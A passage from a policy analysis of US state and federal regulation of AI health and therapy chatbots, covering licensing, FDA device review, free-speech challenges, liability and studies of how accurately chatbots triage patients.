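Nevada is stricter than Illinois with clinicians. It bars them from using AI in providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks, including managing session notes, but must check what it produces. A licensing board can discipline a clinician who breaks these rules. Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do counselors' mental health work.

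The law permits advertising for self-help products that don't purport to offer professional care. Providers face a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

*AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV), presents the law as protection against platforms that offered "therapy" without credentials or oversight. The association led the campaign for the law. Its members know what therapy involves, but they also benefit from keeping a cheap competitor off the market.

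### The seven states on Becker's list

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, lists Illinois, Nevada and five states that acted in 2026. Only four of the seven broadly forbid companies from offering AI therapy without a professional.

| State | In force since | Does it ban AI therapy without a professional? | Enforcement against companies |
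|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Yes | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Maine | July 2026 | Yes | Unfair trade practice law |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Yes | State investigation, with no fine specified for offering therapy |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Yes, if a company offers it | Attorney general or private lawsuit |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Only if "specifically programmed" for mental health care | Fine of up to $15,000 per violation |
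| Colorado | August 2026 | No, but it restricts claims | Consumer protection law |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No, but it restricts claims | $5,000 per violation, or private lawsuit |

The bill that the Colorado General Assembly (2026) first considered would have barred companies from offering psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted law, *House Bill 26-1195* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), omits that provision but prohibits a company from claiming that its AI provides psychotherapy, equals a licensed therapist or keeps conversations as confidential as a therapist would. Therapists may let AI talk to a client therapeutically only if they take part in real time. The act exempts wellness tools, such as those for journaling or coaching, that don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

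The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added seven sections to the state's laws on professions and one to its laws on commerce. According to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, nobody in Maine may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it. The same article describes a Nebraska law that forbids a chatbot to represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

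Rhode Island copied much of the Illinois act but narrowed it. The amended text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) defines therapy as services to "diagnose or treat," without the word "improve," and exempts FDA-cleared AI tools. Under that text, the act took effect on passage in June. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives the effective date as January 1, 2027, possibly confusing the act with the state's separate law on companion chatbots, which takes effect in 2027.

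The ban in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies to corporations and other entities. It requires a mental health professional, but not always a licensed one, because the term includes some unlicensed psychotherapists. Vermont defines mental health services as those provided through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions," where a decision is the final clinical determination on diagnosis or treatment. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot only makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the user. A court might reject that argument because the bill's primary intent, as quoted in VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026), is to prohibit "independent AI therapy bots."

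Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. According to Moen, the chatbots must disclose that they are AI before use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. Moen also reports that California's governor vetoed an AI therapy bill.

### Why mental health, and what the laws leave out

Mental health is an obvious place for these laws to start because a therapist can treat a patient through conversation alone, while a doctor usually has to examine the patient and a pharmacist has to supply a drug. The Petrie-Flom Center essay cites a study in which chatbots stigmatized mental illness, mishandled emergencies and encouraged delusions.

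Deaths have also influenced legislators. In a statement from Colorado House Democrats, Senator Judy Amabile cited lawsuits over "wrongful and horrifying deaths" as a reason not to let chatbots replace mental health providers.

The therapy bans therefore have little effect on the three test requests. In Illinois, an assistant can tell the dizzy man that he is dehydrated without violating the therapy act. But dizziness and shortness of breath are also symptoms of a panic attack. If the assistant tells him he is having one and teaches him a breathing exercise, the state could argue that the assistant has diagnosed and treated a mental health problem.

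The same overlap exists for diet and drugs. A meal plan for kidney disease is not therapy, but a plan to treat anorexia probably is. The warfarin question is also outside these laws, but Nevada's definition of mental health care includes psychiatry, so a system specifically programmed to adjust antidepressant doses would violate AB 406.

Delaware is the main exception. According to Cooley, the state's House Bill 191 bars nonhuman entities from practicing medicine and from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse." The ban on practicing medicine could cover the dizzy man's diagnosis, but a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was the practice of medicine.

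A New York bill, S7263, would go further by making a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in professions including medicine and pharmacy. Injured users could sue, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would not protect the owner. The owner could be liable for a diagnosis for the dizzy man or a new warfarin dose, but probably not for the meal plan, because New York lets anyone plan a diet.

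S7263 was still a bill in early 2026. Tobey and colleagues did not list it among the enacted laws in their September survey, although the survey concentrated on companion and mental health chatbots. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports a different law, which restricts companion chatbots. Any bill the New York legislature has not passed by the end of December will have to start again in the new session.

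### Whether the laws restrict protected speech

Bans on false claims of licensure are the easiest of these laws to defend. Fraud has long been an exception to free-speech protection, and the state can check whether a chatbot has a license without judging its advice. AB 489 could be harder to defend when applied to fiction. If a user asks for a bedtime story in which a doctor comforts a bear, the system's output would include the word "doctor", but nobody would think a doctor was giving advice. A court could avoid the problem by applying the law only when the words imply a real license.

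The rules in Tennessee, Nevada and Colorado are more open to legal challenge because they may forbid some truthful claims. If a careful trial found that an app relieved mild depression as well as weekly sessions with a counselor, the company might still violate Colorado's law by advertising the app as equivalent to a therapist. The company could cite the July ruling that let Louisiana counselors describe their work as "psychological." Colorado could answer that "equivalent" would still mislead customers, because a licensed therapist also offers confidentiality and a board that hears complaints. That is a good answer, but it would be weaker if the advertisement only reported the trial's results.

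The therapy bans face a more serious challenge after *Chiles*. If a company persuaded a court that its chatbot's output is speech, Illinois would have trouble arguing that a therapeutic conversation is conduct.

Illinois could distinguish *Chiles* by pointing out that its act concerns qualifications and doesn't favor one side of a debate about therapy. The ban applies whether a chatbot encourages a depressed man to quit his job or to keep it.

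But a human coach who wants to give therapy can study and apply for a license, while software cannot. A chatbot company can't comply by hiring a licensed therapist either, because Illinois doesn't let therapists have AI talk to clients therapeutically. The rule therefore bans chatbots from giving therapy and leaves them no way to qualify. A court that applied strict scrutiny would ask why disclosure and privacy rules like Utah's were not enough. Illinois could cite the evidence of chatbots mishandling emergencies, which is stronger than any evidence Florida had against its health coach, but it would still need to show that less restrictive rules don't prevent those failures.

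A challenger could also argue that the exemption for religious counseling is viewpoint discrimination. A pastor may counsel a depressed man in explicitly religious terms without a license, but a secular coach who offers therapy for the same condition needs one. However, states have long exempted religious healers from medical licensing, and a court might treat this exemption the same way.

The ACLU of Rhode Island raised a First Amendment objection in its *Testimony on 26-S 2197* (2026), before the bill passed. The group supported rules on AI but warned that the word "improve" in the bill would cover sports, games and most self-help materials. Legislators removed the word, which makes Rhode Island's ban easier to defend than the Illinois one.

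### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Companies may not need to win these constitutional arguments if the federal government overrides the state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI.

The order doesn't cancel any state law. According to Cooley, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits, a Commerce Department review of "onerous" state laws, and a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework. To defeat the Illinois ban in court, the Justice Department would have to show that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. A conflict with the president's preference for lighter regulation isn't enough. Congress, however, can pass a statute that overrides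 conflicting state laws.

General licensing statutes are a less obvious target for federal preemption. Pennsylvania's medical practice act doesn't mention AI, and the board would make the same accusation against a human impostor. If Congress overrode only laws that single out AI, Illinois would lose its therapy ban, but Pennsylvania could still sue under its practice act. A statute that overrode any state law as applied to AI could also stop medical boards from enforcing practice acts against AI systems.

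AB 489 falls between these categories because it applies old title rules to AI companies. If Congress overrode it but kept general licensing laws in place, California could still enforce section 2054, its older rule on who may use the title "doctor". The state would then have to prove that a rule about signs and advertisements covers what a chatbot writes in conversation.

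## Whether licensing can hold AI health advisers to account

Licensing laws could survive every free-speech challenge and still do little to make AI health advice safer. Licensing is meant to protect patients by testing practitioners, limiting what they may do and punishing those who do it badly. Legislators designed those steps for one person working in one state, but an AI company serves every state with the same model and may replace that model several times a year.

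### What each part of a license would mean for a model

Doctors have to pass examinations before they treat patients, and AI models can pass similar tests. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on a set of licensing-style questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites this figure but warns that such scores are a poor guide to safety. A high score is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor, because the doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision.

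The model may also have been trained on the exam questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) let two models memorize the published part of their safety test. Both then scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the private questions. An exam for models would therefore need secret questions. Repeating the exam after each update would be easier, since software can take a test overnight.

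A license also sets a scope of practice. A dietitian may plan a diabetic's meals, for example, but may not prescribe insulin, while a general-purpose assistant takes questions about both. A state could license only the health section of a product, but early testers of ChatGPT Health held most of their health conversations outside it. The permitted scope would also vary by state. Florida allows only licensed professionals to plan meals for a kidney patient and New York doesn't have this restriction, so an assistant would have to find out where the patient lives before answering. About 40 states belong to a compact that makes it faster for doctors to get licenses in several states, and they could agree on something similar for software.

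If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the medical board knows whom to investigate. But a health app may run on a model that one company trained, another adapted and a hospital offers to its patients. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, a summary of one licensing proposal, cites freely downloadable models and third-party add-ons as reasons responsibility is hard to assign. The problem is smaller for ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains and offers to the public. A state could hold the company that deals with the user responsible, but that rule would cover no one when a person runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

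Doctors take courses to keep their knowledge current. AI companies update their models often, so the greater danger is that an update makes the advice worse. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from four families. Overall accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points in one family and 2.7 in another. Google's Gemini Pro gained 25 points but recognized slightly fewer emergencies than the older version. A licensing scheme would have to require a new test after each important change. It would also have to define which changes are important, since a company can, for example, alter its assistant's standing instructions without changing the model.

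Insurance compensates injured patients and can make careless doctors pay more. An AI company can buy malpractice coverage too, and Utah requires it in its pilot program. But doctors mostly make mistakes independently of one another, which lets an insurer predict its losses. One flaw in a model could injure thousands of people in the same week. If 1,000 of them had valid claims for $1 million each, the total would be $1 billion. A start-up could not pay that, and an insurer might refuse to cover it.

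### A small error rate among millions of users

Complaints and discipline are the hardest parts of licensing to adapt, because boards mostly wait for someone to report a problem. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million people a day seeking health information and attributes all of them to ChatGPT Health. Only a small group could use that product then, so the figure presumably covers ChatGPT as a whole.

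Suppose a tenth of these people are Americans who want advice about their own symptoms, diet or medicines, and one answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that could seriously hurt someone. The assistant would give 4,000 dangerous answers a day, or about 1.5 million a year. California has about 12% of the US population, so its share would be about 175,000. The state's medical board receives roughly 10,000 complaints a year about doctors. If the assistant made these mistakes a tenth as often, it would still give Californians about 17,500 dangerous answers a year.

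Few of these answers would lead to a complaint, because many users would ignore the advice or recover anyway, and others would never learn it was wrong. The comparison also overstates the board's work, because the mistakes aren't all separate cases. If a model keeps telling people with a certain kind of chest pain to rest, one investigation and one correction could prevent thousands of bad answers, while disciplining one doctor does much less to correct the others.

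A board could learn more by sampling conversations than by waiting for complaints. If doctors read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no dangerous answers, the board could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations contained one. At ten minutes each, the reading would take 500 hours, or about three months of one doctor's time. The board would need the legal power to demand the conversations and a way to protect users' privacy.

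A board might hesitate to suspend the model even after finding a serious flaw. A suspended doctor's patients can usually see someone else, but suspending a popular assistant would cut off millions of people, most of whom were getting acceptable answers. An order to fix the flaw by a deadline would be more practical, but one state's order would protect only its own residents unless the company changed the product everywhere.

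### How well licensing works for human practitioners

Evidence from human professions supports basic licensing better than it supports strict licensing. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees estimated that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. They based this estimate on differences in when American states and cities began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940.

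Examination scores also seem to measure something that matters to patients. Norcini and colleagues (2014) linked the licensing examination scores of about 2,500 foreign-trained doctors to roughly 61,000 hospital stays. A score 20 points higher was associated with a 4% lower risk of patient death. Doctors with higher scores may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the examination saves lives.

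Stricter licensing rules have a weaker record. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with lenient and strict dental licensing. The recruits from strict states had no better teeth, although people in those states paid more for dental care. A 2016 study by Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing used insurance claims to compare states that let nurse practitioners work more independently with states that didn't. Tighter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%, and the researchers found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

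Boards also miss many doctors whom hospitals consider unsafe. In 2011, the consumer group Public Citizen examined two decades of national records on 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to practice there. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Some of those hospitals may have acted for minor reasons, but the figure suggests that a license is weak evidence that anyone is watching a doctor's work.

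None of these studies concerns software. Supporters of licensing AI would compare today's assistants to the midwives of 1900, who often had no formal training and had never been tested. Opponents would compare the assistants to nurse practitioners, who charge less than doctors and treat routine problems about as well. Which comparison is better depends on how good the assistants' advice is.

### What models get right and what their users do

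The largest trial of the public's use of AI for medical decisions found a wide gap between the medical knowledge in the models and what users learned from them. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the trial involved 1,298 people in Britain and ten invented medical scenarios. The researchers, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the three models they tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024.

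Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. A control group that used search engines or other usual sources did about as well.

Users and models both contributed to the failures. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that people left out important facts and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever," and the model correctly told that person to go to the hospital. The other called the headache "terrible," and the model suggested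 lying down in a dark room. A good doctor would have asked the second person how suddenly the pain began.

The participants were acting out scenarios and weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than real patients. Still, the trial shows why a licensing examination that tests only the model could mislead a board. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a tidy test case and the vague first message a patient types, a gap doctors learn to close by asking questions.

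Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 scenarios and varied details such as the patient's race or insurance, which produced 960 conversations. The assistant handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but it recommended care too slowly for more than half of the emergencies. Its suicide hotline alerts also seemed less reliable when users described a specific plan to hurt themselves than in some lower-risk cases.

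The 51.6% figure for emergencies is less reliable than it looks. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the figure came from four scenarios about two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 wrong answers, and a physician who reviewed the asthma cases for the researchers doubted that the emergency room was the only acceptable answer.

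Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the four scenarios to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under the original instructions, which made the models choose one of four letters, they underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios in patients' language and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%, but it was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter. Most of the free answers gave conditional advice, such as to see a doctor that day and go to the emergency room if a home test came back high, but the scoring couldn't give credit for the condition.

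The results show that the same model could pass or fail a licensing examination depending on how examiners ask for the answer. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that it is safe.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found fewer missed emergencies when they tested 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases in March 2026. The chatbots underestimated 5.5% of the emergencies, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Of all the wrong answers, 97% recommended more urgent care than the case needed. Each test message contained every relevant fact and usually ran to more than 500 words, much more than a distressed person is likely to type.

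In tests that ran until June 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 24 AI systems questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. Most of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A patient would have even more trouble noticing an omission than a false statement.

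*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from real patients. In 2025, 100 adults at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, before seeing a doctor. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and raters found its treatment plans about as safe as the doctors', though less practical. But the clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the study left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints. With only 100 patients, the study could easily have missed a problem that affects 1% of conversations.

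Companies have released newer models since most of these tests. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had 71% fewer problems with health facts, according to ArentFox Schiff. Better knowledge alone might not have helped the participants in the Oxford trial, whose models could already identify the right diagnosis in most cases. A board would most want to know how often people come to harm after following a current assistant's advice, compared with similar people who have no assistant, but none of these studies measured this.

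### When the FDA treats an assistant as a medical device

The FDA can require safety evidence before a product reaches patients in any state, which would avoid 50 separate examinations. It has this power only over medical devices. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and FDA documents confirm that this includes generative AI. Intended use depends mainly on what the maker says about a product, but the agency can also consider how it works.

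Congress excluded two kinds of software that resemble health assistants. The first encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The second supports health professionals' decisions and must let them check the basis for each recommendation themselves. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* traces the criteria for this second exclusion to the 21st Century Cures Act. An assistant that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for it, because its users aren't professionals.

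On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software and general wellness products. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement against some software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment. It will also pay less attention to wellness products that measure things like blood pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented them as a way to promote it. The guidance isn't legally binding. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the changes add flexibility in places but are not a wholesale revision.

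A meal plan for a healthy marathon runner fits the wellness category. The plan for the woman with kidney disease doesn't, because it manages a disease. In *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lawyers at Faegre Drinker advise companies to avoid tying wellness claims to specific conditions. Telling the dizzy man whether he needs an ambulance is even further from wellness. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists urgent decisions among the features that can bring software under the FDA's oversight.

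A company can answer that it never intended its assistant for these uses, as OpenAI says of its health product. But the FDA could conclude that this description doesn't match the product, because OpenAI invites users to connect their medical records to it.

The FDA has little experience with such products. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed medical protocol determines what happens, under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only over whether this arrangement counts as generative AI making a medical decision.

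### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, the FDA published a paper that borrows from the way doctors qualify. It first proposes to rate each function of an AI device on two scales. One scale measures how much the software does, from giving neutral information, through recommending an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

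According to Innolitics, the agency's examples include suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy, which is low risk, and telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room, which is high risk even though the software only supplies words. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the risk rating if the answer still points the user toward an action. Advice to patients may be rated riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to check it.

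This scheme separates the three test requests better than most practice acts do. Explaining the leaflet that comes with warfarin would rate low, and recommending a new dose for tonight would rate high. The rating wouldn't depend on whether the company charged a fee or whether a pharmacist was filling a prescription.

The FDA would then test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, and not just the underlying model. The agency describes the approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The first stage would be automated tests of up to ten abilities, including recognizing emergencies, asking for missing information, calculating doses and staying within the product's intended use. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency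 room would count against a product.

The second stage would test the product in more realistic conditions. A company might run its software on old patient messages, or let it produce answers that nobody acts on while doctors treat the patients as usual. It might also hire actors to play patients, have clinicians judge real cases or run a full trial. Tests with actors and full trials would come closest to detecting the problem found in the Oxford study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

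The pass mark for AI health advisers is undecided. The FDA suggests comparing their answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the performance of a typical clinician. The typical clinician is an easier standard, but it may be the more relevant one for users who would otherwise see such a clinician, though many would otherwise see nobody.

After a product went on sale, its maker could repeat the tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting weaker evidence at the start. This approach would suit software that changes often, but the first users would bear more of the risk. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to accept them.

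FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* poses 26 questions, on which the public had until October 19 to comment. It says it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new powers from Congress. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says a formal policy could be months or years away. It also points out that the discussion paper doesn't explain when an AI product is a device, which is the first thing the maker of a general-purpose assistant needs to know.

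### Proposals to license AI systems

Some scholars want states or a new body to license the software itself. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device law developed around narrow tools, such as a program that looks for one disease on a scan, and fits poorly with a model that can discuss any disease.

Under one proposal, a developer would first apply for a core license listing what its model was competent to do. The model would then go through an "AI residency," supervised work like a young doctor's. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* reproduces the plan for oversight after that. "Digital boards" would take complaints, put a system on probation, order its developer to fix it or revoke its license. A public database would list disciplined models. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable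 for a system with a restricted license, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence.

Under this plan a named company would hold the license, which directly addresses the missing practitioner. The plan leaves the problem of volume largely unsolved, because a digital board that relied on complaints would have the same trouble as a medical board. A residency would also lose much of its value if the developer replaced the model soon afterward. Penn LDI reports that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed the licensing approach in 2026, especially for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision. Most assistants that only answer questions would then be a lower priority.

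The Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law that would use licensing to let AI into medicine faster. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice, whose members would include technologists and clinicians. The board would issue three classes of license, with four levels of autonomy, and would have to decide on each application within 90 days of its completion. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote. An earlier version, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), said that regulation must not protect the incomes of human practitioners.

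The deadline would help small companies, which can't wait years for permission. The voting rule is harder to defend, because slightly more than a third of the board's members could block a restriction even if the board discovered that a class of products was hurting people. Occupational boards have often favored existing practitioners, but this one could err just as badly by restricting too little.

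### Supervision by a named clinician

A state could instead require a licensed clinician to supervise the AI, which would keep the existing system of discipline and malpractice liability. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Supervision works best when the doctor sees each patient, as in the AMIE study.

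Doctors can't review every question to a popular assistant. If a doctor spent one minute on each of 40 million daily users, the reviews would take about 667,000 hours a day, which would require more than 83,000 doctors working eight-hour days. A company would have to choose which conversations to send for review, and the AI would probably make that choice. If the AI mistook a dizzy man's blood clot for dehydration, a doctor might never see his message.

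Supervision also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but they often left out its good suggestions and scored below many of the AI systems working alone. In August, Emanuel and his coauthors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that keeping doctors involved may make some care worse. They expect AI to be ready for some medical work without supervision by 2030.

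That argument concerns the quality of advice, but a supervising doctor also gives an injured patient someone to sue and a board someone to discipline. Still, it would be unfair to blame a doctor who had no realistic chance to catch the mistake. A state could drop the supervision requirement for a task once trials showed that AI did it better alone, provided the company took over the liability.

### Product liability

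Product liability law lets injured people sue a manufacturer over a defective design or a missing warning, without anyone having to decide whether software can practice medicine. A plaintiff could argue that an assistant was defective because it reassured people with dangerous symptoms without asking basic questions, and that a safer design was available. Test results like Weilnhammer's could serve as evidence if competing models handled the same symptoms correctly.

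The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to fix such flaws in every state at once, even if no licensing board has noticed them. The Florida pastor suing OpenAI relies partly on this theory. According to ArentFox Schiff, he also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it.

Liability applies only after someone gets hurt, and it works badly for slow harms that are hard to trace, such as those of a poor diet. It is also uncertain how far courts will treat advice as a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

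FDA review could weaken these lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Devices that the agency clears because they resemble an older product usually don't get that protection. An AI company might accept stricter federal review to face fewer lawsuits, and a patient injured by a product that passed could receive no compensation.

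### Arguments for and against licensing

Medical societies argue that patients need to know who is treating them and whether that person is qualified. The Pennsylvania Medical Society's *PAMED Supports Commonwealth Lawsuit to Protect Patients from Misleading AI Medical Bots* (2026) backs the suit against Character.AI and warns of "scope creep," the gradual spread of medical work to people without a medical license. Boards also argue that they can act before anyone gets hurt. Utah's medical board made a similar argument in objecting to automated prescription renewals.

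Critics reply that doctors have an interest in keeping competitors out, and that the studies of dentists and nurse practitioners found higher prices without better health. The societies can answer that those studies compared stricter and looser rules for trained people. The studies don't show that patients would be safe with an untested adviser.

Advocates of access compare an assistant with what its users would otherwise have. A man who can't get an appointment for three weeks may be better off with an answer that is right nine times out of ten than with no answer. If licensing made health advice too risky for large companies to offer, he might turn to a worse model that no state could easily regulate. Supporters of licensing can point out that the people in the Oxford trial did no better with AI than with a search engine, so the benefit of access is still unproven. But the trial used old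 models, and settling the question would require repeating it with current ones.

Developers object that 50 licensing systems would delay improvements, including corrections to dangerous errors. Fifty systems would also favor the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. A board could let companies correct dangerous errors immediately and test the new version afterward. The cost to small companies is harder to avoid, though states could reduce it by accepting one another's tests.

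The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues for writing rules for conversational AI instead of stretching laws written for people. Such rules could still borrow from licensing where it works best. A state might require independent testing, regular samples of conversations and insurance only for high-risk functions, such as setting a drug dose or telling someone with chest pain to stay home. An assistant could then explain a warfarin leaflet to anyone, but its maker would need permission before letting it choose a patient's dose.
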